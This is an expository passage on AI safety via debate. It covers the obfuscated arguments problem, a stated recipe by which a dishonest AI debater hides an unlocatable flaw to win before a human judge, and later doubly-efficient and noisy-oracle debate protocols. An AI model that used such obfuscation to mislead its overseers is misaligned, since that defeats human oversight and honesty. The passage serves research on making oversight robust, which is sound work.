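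One reader of Hubinger's catalogue argued that this undermines the case for using these methods to make AI safe. If no physical machine can solve problems outside P efficiently, then no trained model can play optimally in a game that solves them, and a safety argument that assumes optimal play doesn't apply to any system people can build. Another reader replied that knowing what would happen under optimal play is still useful, much as a proof that a learning algorithm would succeed with unlimited data gives some reason to trust it with less. That reply is reasonable, but a debater with too little compute, unlike a learning algorithm with too little data, faces an opponent trying to exploit the shortage.

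Barnes and colleagues knew their reasoning mostly assumed debaters who could find flaws in exponentially large objects. They had already seen a small example of how hard finding flaws can be, in a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes, playing both sides, used Bernoulli's principle to argue for the wrong answer. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not say where.

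## 2020: How a dishonest debater can make refutation unaffordable

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that, like the one about the water pipes, contains a fatal error neither side can locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

### The physics debates

By this time the team had changed the rules to deal with evasive and ambiguous debaters. The judges were online workers who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. They could follow an argument but not work out the answer themselves.

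Under the new rules, a dishonest debater could state every claim clearly and still win. She split her answer into subclaims and then split those again. Most were true and at least one was false, but at the early splits nobody could tell which branch contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except to look over every claim. They built arguments like this for puzzles about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and as far as they could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied.

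The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false because he had reached the right answer by another route. For example, he might have solved a mechanics problem using conservation of energy, while his opponent analyzed the forces. His solution proves that her argument fails somewhere, but it has no steps in common with hers, so it doesn't show where. He can say only that each of her steps has a small chance of being wrong. One reader remarked that in the ball puzzle, the honest debater's probabilities were the ones you would give if you knew only that the conclusion was false.

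Irving and others had warned years earlier that debate might fail where perfect play takes too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people can create such situations in ordinary language, on ordinary questions, and that doing so looks much like honest play.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that someone who practised could become good at making them. They had not systematically tried the arguments on other experts, who might have found the flaws. Barnes said an argument about mechanics might look a bit fishy to her, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

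### A recipe for hiding a flaw

Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for defending a statement S that may be false. The debater, Alice, picks a related statement that is probably true if S is true, and about 50% likely to be true if S is false. It must sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support S. She asserts it, argues that S follows from it, and then defends both claims in the same way. After many rounds, either she is defending something true, or she has collected enough false assumptions to make S easy to defend.

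They also give a version in formal logic, where "if B, then S" counts as true whenever B is false. To defend S, Alice picks any statement B that is about as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims that together imply S. The first is "if B, then S", and the second is "if the first claim is true, then S is true".

| S | B | First claim | Second claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true or false | true | true |
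| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false |

If S is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, and which one depends on B. Alice can split each claim again with a fresh B. After 20 rounds, there are about a million claims, one of which is false. She doesn't know which one, and she never has to work out whether any B is true.

Bob can follow the flaw down the tree if he can work out whether B is true at each of the 20 splits. Alice will therefore choose statements that neither of them can settle. Bob then has to guess 20 times in a row, so he finds the false claim about once in a million debates.

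### Is 8051 prime?

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses prime factors. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues develop it into a debate over intervals of numbers.

As a small example, a computer can show that 8051 is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors, without finding those factors. By a theorem of Fermat's, if 8051 were prime, dividing 2^8050 by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 2,274, which a computer can find with about a dozen squarings, without writing out 2^8050 in full. Some composite numbers pass this test, but a refinement called the Miller–Rabin test catches those too, with a negligible chance of error and also without revealing the factors.

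Alice claims that 8051 is prime. A composite number has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is just under 90, so she only has to claim that none of the 88 numbers from 2 to 89 divides 8051. She splits them into eight intervals of 11 numbers, from 2–12 up to 79–89, and says that no interval contains a factor.

Seven of her eight claims are true, but the claim about 79–89 is false because 8051 = 83 × 97. If Bob picks that interval, Alice splits it into single numbers. If he then picks 83, the judge does one division and Alice loses. If he picks any other interval or number, her claim about it is true and he loses.

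Bob knows from his test that one of the eight claims is false, but not which one. If he guesses at both splits, he wins 1 time in 88. But 88 is small enough that he can try every division before he speaks instead of guessing.

### The same debate with 2048 bits

Now let x be a 2048-bit product of two 1024-bit primes, such as RSA-2048, the published number that Barnes and Christiano use. The Miller–Rabin test still shows almost at once that x is composite, but only one of the about 2^1024, or 10^308, numbers from 2 to the square root of x divides it.

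Alice needs little compute for her side of the debate. If she halves the range each time, the debate reaches a single number after 1,024 splits. At each split, she writes down a midpoint of at most 1,024 bits and says that neither half contains a factor. She writes about a million bits in total, which is less than a typical phone photo.

If Bob guesses at every split, his chance of reaching the factor is about 1 in 10^308. Even if he considers only primes of the right length, his chance is about 1 in 10^305.

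He could instead factor x before the debate. If he could always tell which half to dispute, his 1,024 choices would reveal a factor, so choosing correctly is at least as hard as factoring. The running time of the best known method for ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, grows faster than any polynomial in the number of bits but much more slowly than an exponential. For a 2048-bit number, the standard formula gives very roughly 10^35 steps, which would take a million computers, each performing a billion steps a second, about 5 trillion years.

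Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor large numbers in polynomial time, and a large enough quantum computer could. The known methods are faster than blind search because they exploit patterns in how numbers multiply. An argument about physics or law may have no such patterns. If one step out of 2^n is wrong and nothing indicates which, Bob has to check about half of them on average, which takes exponential time.

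Obfuscated arguments of more ordinary size can also take a lot of compute to refute. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, considers a computation whose steps are too complicated for a person to judge, although each one breaks down into simpler steps that a person can judge. Suppose there are a million steps and each breaks down into a million simpler ones. If Bob knows which step is wrong, the debaters expand only that one and go through about two million steps in total. If he doesn't know, he has to check all 10^12 simpler steps, so splitting the argument saves no work.

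### Why the PSPACE theorem still holds

A Bob with unlimited computation would find the factor by trying every number. The example therefore doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem, which assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation.

Testing whether a number is prime takes polynomial time, so the judge in the 2018 model could have answered the original question without any debate. Alice's split replaced this easy question about x with hard questions about its factors, and the rules required Bob to answer one of them.

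Barnes and Christiano had expected real debaters to have limited computation, but they had hoped that a trained model would have clever ways of representing problems that would be exponentially large if written out for people. Debate would then let the model write out only the parts the judge needed to see. They now considered this too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This class lies inside PSPACE and is like NP, except that the machine checking the proof may use random numbers and has a small chance of error.

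They thought this limit mattered in practice too. An expert can often be 90% confident of an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes gave Filan an example of how this might happen to a model. An honest model might rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could report how well it did on each half of the training data, and its opponent could dispute either figure. But an efficient model would not have kept those details, so neither debater could argue about them competently.

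### Why cross-examination does not help

Cross-examination catches a debater who changes her meaning to suit the question, but in the factoring debate Alice's meaning never changes. If Bob asks ten saved copies of her whether x has a factor below the midpoint, all ten will say no. Even complete access to Alice's knowledge wouldn't help him, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

Another of the 2020 rules makes things worse for Bob. A debater who wants to choose which claim comes next has to give up a small part of their score. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows about a mistake can accept this loss, since he will win the points back when he exposes it. Against an obfuscated argument, Bob would keep losing points and almost never reach the mistake.

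### Why the judge cannot reject every suspect argument

If the judge ruled against Alice whenever Bob insisted that her argument contained a flaw he couldn't locate, a dishonest Bob could defeat any long, true argument by claiming it had one.

The dishonest debater can turn the factoring debate around. Suppose the honest debater uses a test to argue that x is composite, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof must contain a mistake, though she can't locate it. Each debater now claims that the other's argument has a flaw that nobody can find.

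Barnes and Christiano don't think debate would fail on this example. The proof is short, and the honest debater could probably convince the judge that finding a mistake in it would be far easier than factoring x. If nobody finds one, that is good evidence that the proof is correct. Longer arguments are harder to judge because the judge can't tell how difficult a mistake would be to find. Barnes and Christiano note that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

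Suppose an argument has a million steps and the judge checks 1,000 of them at random. If exactly one step is wrong, the judge misses it 99.9% of the time and finds no errors, just as if every step were correct. The judge therefore can't avoid accepting falsehoods without also rejecting truths.

Random checks do work if an argument fails only when many of its steps are wrong. If 1% of the million steps were wrong, 1,000 checks would miss all of them only about 4 times in 100,000. Barnes and Christiano concluded that the judge can trust arguments that are robust in this sense, or small enough that the debaters can find any flaw. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

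### Proposed fixes

Banning arguments that look obfuscated might work for the factoring argument, which looks very different from an honest proof. It is harder in physics, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano sketched two honest arguments for comparison, and each had around 30 claims with less than half the tree filled in. At the end points they had reached, the largest disagreement between the debaters was about 100% against 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. That is probably too much to ask of a person. Small doubts also add up, so an argument that needs 30 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, holds only 74% of the time.

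A judge can't reliably catch a dishonest debater by requiring debaters to give their real reasons. The dishonest debater didn't reach her answer through the argument she presents, but the honest debater may not have either. If he used intuitions and shortcuts that a layperson can't check, he also has to construct a different argument for the judge.

A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether his opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that the honest debater could prove his case. The debater might think the argument is obfuscated because he has solved many physics problems and his opponent's approach feels messy. The judge hasn't solved those problems, so he can't check that feeling.

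Under the 2020 rules, debaters could already express uncertainty by giving probabilities that depended on earlier answers. Bob could say that Alice's first claim was 50% likely to be true, and that her second was certainly false if the first was true. He would be stating exactly what he knows, but that alone doesn't help the judge decide whether to believe him. A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, uses probability estimates differently.

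**Learning rules that people can read.** Christiano was working on a method called imitative generalisation, or "learning the prior", for knowledge that comes from patterns in data. The method would search for a written set of rules that people find plausible in advance and that also helps them predict the training data. Barnes's example is a guide to dog breeds. If every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, a neural network may learn to recognise snow. People who know what dogs are would reject "a husky is a picture with snow in it" and prefer a description of the animal. The debaters could then appeal to the rules without reviewing all the data. Barnes told Filan that they had no version that seemed likely to work. The rules would have to be about as easy to optimise as a neural network and still be understandable to a person.

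**Challenge Alice with a similar problem.** *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes letting Bob give Alice related problems to test whether she can solve problems of that kind. Bob writes these problems himself, so he can build in a solution that only he knows. In the factoring debate, he could multiply two large primes and ask Alice which interval contains a factor of the product. If she can't answer, the judge has little reason to believe her when she says that the intervals for x are empty. This works because factoring problems are easy to create together with their answers. The post acknowledges that the approach fails in other cases.

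### Defeaters and their cost

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), Abram Demski assumed that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of why it is bad, and that every bad defeater has a defeater too. He assumed this instead of assuming that a good answer can be broken down into steps that people can check.

After each turn in his debate, the judge assesses the latest statement as if nobody would answer it. A debater who seems to refute the previous statement gains one point and the opponent loses two, so the debate is not zero-sum. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets no points.

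In his example, someone asks how to spend $100. The first AI suggests a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work. The first replies that a friend could take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The second concedes. Both AIs finish with a score of minus one, so the second would have done better to concede straight away. Under these rules, an objection is worth making only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as to be refuted.

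Alice's claim that the 2048-bit number is prime meets Demski's assumption. Its defeater is a 1,024-bit factor, which the judge can check with one division, but Bob can't find it. If he says that a factor must exist and the judge isn't convinced, he scores nothing, just as he would if he conceded, and Alice loses nothing. Demski recognised that his argument for honesty depended on how hard lies are to refute. If refuting them is so hard that opponents mostly don't try, debaters can lie as much as they like.

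Demski also expected debate to have less computational power than the PSPACE argument suggests. In that argument, the judge accepts a claim about a large computation if nobody successfully challenges it. Demski's judge evaluates each claim on its merits, and the later rounds only protect the judge from being misled. Debate of this kind reaches only NP, close to the class that Barnes and Christiano reached by limiting the debaters.

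After a discussion in the comments, Demski conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring system to a zero-sum game. He had designed the system to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever. But if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell honest play from dishonest play under either system.

### Writing everything down

A reader of *Debate update* suggested that each debater first write out a full argument in language the judge can understand. Each would read the other's argument and could quote from it during the debate. If Bob says a passage is unsupported, Alice has to point to the sentences that support it. She can no longer invent new subclaims as the debate goes on, and Bob can read the whole argument before choosing what to attack.

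Barnes replied that this does work and was close to how she imagined running debates in practice. However, the debaters need enough time to write down the whole argument. Polynomial-time debaters can write only polynomially long arguments, so the method doesn't get beyond MA.

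## 2023: Doubly-efficient debate, in which the argument is written out in full

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered only arguments short enough to write out in full. They proved that an honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem directly, and that the judge may need to consult a person about only one step.

### What the definition requires

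The paper measures a debate protocol by the honest debaters' running time, the judge's running time and the number of questions the judge asks the oracle. In a doubly-efficient protocol, the honest debaters run in polynomial time and the judge does far less work than they do. The judge's running time may grow at most linearly with the lengths of the input and a single oracle question. The number of questions must grow more slowly than the input and is ideally constant.

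The time limit applies only to the honest debater, who defends the correct answer, whichever answer that is. The honest debater must win even against an opponent with unlimited computation. A debater limited to n³ steps may therefore have to beat an opponent who uses 2ⁿ steps or more.

In slides for a 2024 conference talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as requiring that lying be harder than refuting a lie. The definition is stricter, because a lie must fail no matter how much computation the dishonest debater uses.

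The debater with the correct answer can then always earn the higher expected reward with a strategy it has enough compute to run, so the paper proposes using such games for training. People answer the judge's questions only during training. Once the system is in use, the two models still debate, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### Delegated computation

The idea comes from an older problem, in which someone with a weak computer sends a calculation to a powerful one and wants to check the result without repeating the work. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, gives the example of volunteers who lend their home computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. A malicious volunteer could falsely report that a batch contains nothing unusual, and the organisers would have to search the batch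 again to detect the lie.

Earlier interactive proofs could convince a weak verifier of very hard claims, but the honest prover needed more than polynomial time, even for easy problems. "Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles" (2008) introduced proofs in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time. The guarantee still holds against a dishonest prover with unlimited computation.

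The verifier saves more work when more of the calculation can run in parallel. Computers can add a million numbers in about 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. For a calculation like this, the verifier's time is nearly proportional to the length of the input. If each of a million steps needs the result of the step before, the verifier saves nothing. The method also relies on algebra that doesn't work when a calculation queries a black box.

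Canetti, Riva and Rothblum found a simpler method, in which a client sends the same job to several servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one is honest. They published it in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) and in a journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). All the servers start from the same state, so if two disagree about the result, there must be a first step at which their records differ. As Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues explain in *Verde* (2025), the client finds that step by binary search and reruns it, which identifies at least one server that is wrong.

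At each comparison, the servers send a hash, which is a short fingerprint of their memory, instead of the whole memory. The client compares the hashes. This saves a lot of reading, but the guarantee then holds only against opponents who can't find two different memories with the same hash, which an opponent with unlimited computation could do.

This method is already practical. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum tested a prototype for Windows programs on commercial cloud servers. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) report in *Refereed Learning* that one of the 2013 protocols is in commercial use, where it gives competing agents an incentive to be truthful. Arun and colleagues adapted the method to training and running neural networks. They put the total compute at less than ten times the amount needed to run the program once, while a cryptographic proof from a single server takes at least 10,000 times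 that amount.

Two honest servers could disagree because computers round the results of arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips use different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes every chip use the same order, but a small language model took about 60% longer to run with it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Goldwasser and colleagues as their inspiration. They don't cite Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, whose protocol is closer to theirs. The new element in the 2023 paper is the judgement oracle, which lets some steps of the computation be questions for a person.

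### Halving a computation of a million steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give two protocols for an oracle that always answers the same question the same way. A noisy oracle needs a more complicated protocol. In both of the simpler protocols, Alice, Bob and the judge all know the program in advance. For language models, the program is a set of written instructions, some of which call for human judgement. The program runs for T steps and uses S bits of memory, and each question it sends to the oracle is at most l bits long.

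Suppose a government wants to know whether most of a million public comments support a proposed law. The instructions are to decide whether a person would call each comment supportive and keep a running count. If each comment counts as one step, T is 1,000,000. A person who spent 30 seconds on each comment would need about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work.

The first protocol is the halving protocol from 2018. Alice claims that 520,000 of a million comments are supportive and states how many of the first 500,000 are. Bob picks the half whose count he disputes, and they repeat this until a single comment remains, which one person reads. This takes 20 splits, because 2^20 is 1,048,576.

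If T is polynomial, this protocol is already doubly efficient. Alice runs the program once, and Bob's checks of the midpoints again add up to about one run. More exactly, each does O(T log T) work, where O means "up to a constant factor". The log T factor, about 20 here, comes from keeping track of the program's position in memory.

These bounds count a question to the oracle as a single step. A real debater has to predict how a person would answer each question, which may take a full run of a large model.

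The judge checks about log T snapshots of S bits each and then one step of the program, which takes O(S log T) time. To check that step, the judge asks a person at most one question, however long the program runs. Without an oracle, the best single-prover protocol the paper cites, by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, takes the verifier roughly S² steps.

Counting comments takes little memory, since a snapshot needs only the position and the running total. Other tasks take much more. If the instructions are to revise a 100,000-word contract, every snapshot contains the whole contract as it stood at that moment, and the judge has to read about 20 copies of it.

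### Writing out every step

The second protocol avoids this. Alice writes out the transcript of the computation, which records what the program writes at every step. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, together with the earlier entries it depends on. The judge looks up those entries and checks the step. Alice wins if the step is correct; otherwise Bob wins.

For the public comments, Alice writes a million lines, each with her verdict on one comment and the count so far. Bob needs 20 bits to name a line. If he names line 604,112, a person reads only that comment and decides whether it is supportive, and the judge checks that the count changed accordingly.

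If Alice's final count is wrong, at least one line must be wrong, because a program that starts correctly and takes only correct steps ends with the right answer. Bob finds the wrong line by running the program himself and comparing his lines with Alice's. If Alice has followed the program correctly, there is no wrong line for Bob to find, even with unlimited computation.

Both debaters again need O(T log T) time. The judge's time is O(l log T), because a disputed question has at most about l bits and each bit has a log T-bit address. If a question about the contract is 10,000 bits long, or about 200 words, the addresses total about 200,000 bits. A computer can follow the addresses, so a person reads only the 200 words.

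| | Halving | Writing out every step |
|---|---|---|
| Problems covered | Those a known program decides in T steps with S bits of memory | Those a known program decides in T steps |
| Honest debater's time | O(T log T) | O(T log T) |
| Opponent's time | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Judge's time | O(S log T) | O(l log T) |
| Questions for people | A constant number | A constant number |
| Judge's reading in the contract example | About 20 copies of the contract | About 200 words, plus addresses |

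The judge also has to know that Bob has listed the right earlier entries. Otherwise Bob could make a correct step look wrong by citing the wrong line. This is easy to check when everyone knows in advance which entries each step uses, as in the comments example, where line 604,112 always builds on line 604,111.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this protocol a debate with cross-examination. Their definition also lets the debaters and the judge question separate copies of a debater, but this protocol doesn't need the copies. For a language model, questioning a separate copy only means removing the earlier messages from its context.

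### Why Alice can't hide the flaw

In an obfuscated argument, Alice chooses how to split her claim, so she can choose subclaims that neither debater can check. In the 2023 protocols, she cannot choose the split because the program fixes the steps.

For example, in the earlier debate about whether 8051 was prime, Alice chose the intervals. Now suppose the program is Fermat's test, which finds the remainder when 2^8050 is divided by 8051. The program starts with 2 and finds this remainder in 12 steps. Each step squares the last remainder, doubles the result if the next exponent is odd, and takes the remainder on division by 8051.

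Alice needs the final remainder to be 1, as it would be if 8051 were prime. She could copy the true values up to step 10 and then write 1 at step 11, because squaring 1 gives 1 at step 12.

| Step | Power of 2 | True remainder | Alice's remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 503 | 4,704 | 4,704 |
| 9 | 1,006 | 3,468 | 3,468 |
| 10 | 2,012 | 6,881 | 6,881 |
| 11 | 4,025 | 460 | 1 |
| 12 | 8,050 | 2,274 | 1 |

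Bob carries out the same 12 steps, sees that his values first differ from Alice's at step 11, and points to that step. The judge squares 6,881, doubles the result and divides by 8051. The remainder is 460, so Alice loses. Bob can do this without knowing that the factors of 8051 are 83 and 97.

For a 2048-bit number, this test takes about 2,000 steps, which a laptop can finish in well under a second. Alice would prefer a program that tries every possible factor, but that takes about 10^308 steps, so she could never write out its transcript. She also can't hide the error in a long transcript, because she can write only as many lines as the program has steps, and Bob has enough compute to check them all.

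An honest Alice can also lose over a single mistake. Suppose most of the public comments do support the law, and she predicts people's verdicts correctly 99.99% of the time. She will make about 100 mistakes in a million lines, and Bob can win by pointing to any of them, even though 100 comments barely change the count. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the debaters always know what the oracle would answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that this assumption may attribute too much power to AI systems, and they leave open whether approximate predictions could be enough.

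### Arguments that nobody can write out

These guarantees require the argument to have a written form of polynomial length that people could check in full if they had the time, though nobody has to carry out the full check.

This covers far fewer problems than the 2018 theorem seemed to cover, unless P = PSPACE. If a program uses polynomial memory but runs for 2ⁿ steps, the halving protocol still gives the right verdict, though the honest debater needs exponential compute.

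A transcript may be short enough and still not be an argument that a person can assess. The arithmetic inside a neural network has a transcript of polynomial length, and in the system of Arun and colleagues, a referee can settle a dispute about it by redoing one operation. The referee learns which server ran the network correctly, but not whether the network's answer is true. In a debate, the steps have to be reasons that a person would accept for the answer, and the network's multiplications are not reasons of that kind.

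Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that very capable systems may solve problems in polynomial time without having any polynomial-length argument that people could verify. In theory, debate could handle such problems if both debaters had unlimited computation, but this would also bring back obfuscated arguments. In the 2023 paper, they ask whether an intermediate model could avoid both difficulties. The 2024 slides still list obfuscated arguments as future work.

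*Refereed Learning* shows how much work an honest prover may have to do when there is no short transcript to check. Two provers each promote a different model for predicting how proteins interact, and a learner has to choose the more accurate one. To check one prediction, the learner has to make and purify the proteins, then image them with an electron microscope. When every error counts equally, Canetti and colleagues can guarantee that the learner, using only one experiment, chooses a model whose error rate is at most slightly higher, in relative terms, than the better model's.

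Canetti and colleagues' protocol uses halving to check sums over all 2^d possible inputs, where d is the length of an input in bits. The honest prover may have to run both models on all of them. Canetti and colleagues prove that a general protocol with this accuracy can't avoid exponential work. For example, two models may agree on all but two inputs, and nobody can tell which model is better without trying one of those two. Access to the models' code doesn't remove the problem, because a polynomial-time protocol could then solve problems that researchers believe take exponential time. The honest prover can run in polynomial time in special cases, such as when everyone knows that each model's output depends on only a few particular bits of the input.

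### How many bits the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to the technique of writing everything out and asked how much of a debate the judge must read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the fewest bits the judge can read and still always reach the right verdict. The bits can come from the input or the debate, and the judge can choose each one after seeing the last. The length of the debate doesn't count towards this number.

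If a circuit of s two-input logic gates computes the function, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, because Alice can write down the output of every gate and Bob can point to one. That is 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion.

Another method keeps the debate short. Suppose the circuit's last gate is an AND gate and Alice claims that it outputs 0. At least one of the gate's inputs must then be 0, and she points to one. If that input comes from an OR gate, Bob points to one of the OR gate's inputs that he says is 1. They continue down the circuit until they reach one bit of the original input, which the judge looks up. The judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit, plus the input bit. Alice no longer has to write out a million gate values, though the judge reads at most two fewer bits than before.

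The paper's main theorem applies the first method to the judge's own computation, which reads a debate and chooses a winner. After an ordinary debate, Alice can write out this computation as a circuit, gate by gate, and Bob can point to a gate she got wrong. The judge then checks that gate and doesn't have to read the rest of the debate. Because the judge in the 2018 model runs in polynomial time, the circuit has polynomially many gates, and the judge checking a gate reads O(log n) bits.

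The converse also holds. A judge who reads c log₂ n bits can look in at most about n^c different places across all possible values of those bits. The debaters can leave out every round the judge would never read, which makes the debate polynomially long. A polynomial-size table can record where the judge should look next and when to stop.

Judges that read O(log n) bits can therefore decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length advice string that can depend only on the input's length, and here the table serves as the advice.

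No protocol can do much better. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must be able to read any of them, which takes at least log₂ n readings, or 20 for a million bits. A judge who chooses bits at random and errs up to a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 readings.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That estimate leaves out the constant factor. If the judge's procedure takes n³ gates, which is 10^18 for a million bits, their method requires reading about 63 bits, which is still very few.

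It would be hard to prove that any problem in NP needs noticeably more than the minimum number of bits, because a proof that a problem needs log₂ n + 6 bits would also show that its circuits need at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that researchers have proved for a specific problem of this kind is about 5n.

The debaters in the 2026 model again have unlimited computation. This makes little difference when the function has a known circuit of polynomial size, because an honest debater only has to evaluate the circuit. For PSPACE in general, the honest debater must first win the original debate. Nobody knows a polynomial-time way to do that, and shortening the judge's reading doesn't reduce the computation required. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many bits the judge would need to read if the debaters had limited computation, and how questions to people would change that number.

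## 2023–2024: Doubly-efficient debate with noisy human judgement

The protocols above assume that a question gets the same answer whoever the judge asks, but people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also model a judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. If 60% of people would call a comment supportive, the oracle answers "supportive" with probability 0.6, and each query goes to a new randomly chosen person. Researchers already model raters this way when training from human feedback.

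### Why one disputed line no longer settles the debate

The protocol in which Alice writes out every line fails when human answers are random. Suppose 52% of people would call each of the million public comments "supportive". An honest Alice records about 520,000 comments as supportive and 480,000 as not supportive. Bob challenges one of the 480,000, and the judge asks one person, who agrees with Alice only 48% of the time.

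Now suppose 48% of people would call each comment supportive, so an honest count would be about 480,000. A dishonest Alice writes "supportive" on 520,000 lines. Whichever of those lines Bob picks, a single human judge agrees with her 48% of the time. She does exactly as well as the honest Alice did, although an honest run would practically never produce her total. The 2018 simulation protocol failed on coin flips for the same reason, since each step looked plausible even when the full sequence was absurd.

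The judge could ask many people and treat the majority's verdict as correct, unless a comment splits people so evenly that no practical number of answers would show which side is larger.

### Errors that add up

The 2023 solution has Alice state how likely each answer is. The judge can only estimate these probabilities, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors in the ones she states. Over a long computation, these small errors can change the result.

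Suppose a program approves a contract only if people say yes to all 1,000 of its passages. If people always say yes to a sound passage, the program always approves a sound contract. If they say yes 99.9% of the time, it approves a sound contract only 37% of the time. In general, an error of 1/T at each of T steps can change the final probability by a large amount, however big T is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. Let O be the actual oracle and O′ any other. A program M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x,

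|P[M with O says yes] − P[M with O′ says yes]| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of any one answer).

If K is 3, for example, shifting every answer's probability by up to 1 percentage point changes the final probability by less than 3 points.

A program that picks one of T comments at random and reports one person's verdict has a K of about 1. Its chance of saying yes is an average over all the comments, and an average can't change by more than the numbers in it do. The program that needs a yes on every passage has a K of up to T, which is about the worst possible, since K is at most proportional to the number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the average answer in a population with whether the number of yes answers is odd. A single wrong answer changes whether the number is odd, and they consider it almost meaningless to ask for such a statistic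 when the answers are noisy.

The motivating case is a contract in which every passage has to be right, which seems to require the fragile kind of program. A better-designed program can avoid this fragility if people mostly agree. Suppose nine in ten people would pass each sound passage and one in ten would pass a flawed one. A program that asks 101 people about each of the 1,000 passages and follows the majority has a K below 5. Shifting every probability by 20 points would hardly ever change a majority. If people are evenly split on some passages, asking more of them doesn't help.

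### The protocol

Alice claims that the program outputs yes with probability at least two thirds, and Bob claims that the probability is below one third. The program produces one bit at a time, and for each bit the debaters do the following.

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the record so far.
2. A separate copy of each debater names a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's number.
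3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it and disputes Alice's probability.

Suppose Alice says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. The copies name 0.83 and 0.41, which add up to 1.24. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.24, which is below 0.75, so the study is recorded as flawed.

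The sum is random if either number is random. If Bob always names 0.41, Alice's random number still makes every result equally likely, and Bob's does the same if Alice cheats. Neither can steer the outcome, because neither knows the other's number in advance. In the coin-flip example from 2018, Alice would have to say 50% for each flip, and a run of 1,000 heads would then be as unlikely as with a real coin. She also doesn't have to work out in advance where a given set of random numbers would lead, because the debaters draw them as they go.

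If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit decides the outcome. If he stops it, the judge checks only the step he disputed. If that step requires human judgement, the judge asks many people and calculates the fraction who answer yes. Bob wins if this fraction is too far from the probability Alice gave; otherwise Alice wins. If the step is ordinary computation, the judge runs it.

If a dishonest Bob stops the debate as soon as the random numbers go against him, Alice's latest probability goes to the judge, and Bob almost certainly loses if it is accurate.

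### Why the honest side wins at least three times in five

The tolerances depend on a number d, which is 150 times K, rounded up to a whole number. When K is 1, d is 150, and every margin in the proof is a simple multiple of 1/1,200 (about 0.08 percentage points).

An honest Alice estimates each probability to within one of these units, and the judge's estimate is also that accurate with a probability of at least 98%. The judge rules against Alice only if their estimates differ by at least two units, or 1/600. An honest Alice is therefore unlikely to lose, no matter where Bob stops the debate.

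An honest Bob makes his own estimate to within one unit and stops the debate if Alice's figure differs from it by four units or more. If he stops it, her figure is more than three units from the truth, so the judge sees a difference of more than two units and Bob wins. If he doesn't, her figure is at most five units from the truth, which is less than the eight units, or 1/150, that the proof allows.

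A dishonest Alice can therefore misstate each probability only by less than 1/150. The debate then amounts to running the program with a slightly different oracle, and because K is 1, her chance of a yes rises by less than 1/150. For a false claim, the program would have output yes at most a third of the time, and it now does so at most 34% of the time. Adding the chance of bad estimates raises this bound to 40%. By the same reasoning, Alice has at least a 60% chance of winning when the claim is true.

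The theorem covers every problem that a known K-Lipschitz program decides in T steps. The honest debater needs O(K²T log T) time and wins with probability at least 3/5, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The judge asks people O(K²) questions and needs O(K² + l log T) time, where l is the length of a question. Like the deterministic version, the theorem assumes that the debaters can predict human answers, but here they predict what fraction of people would give each answer.

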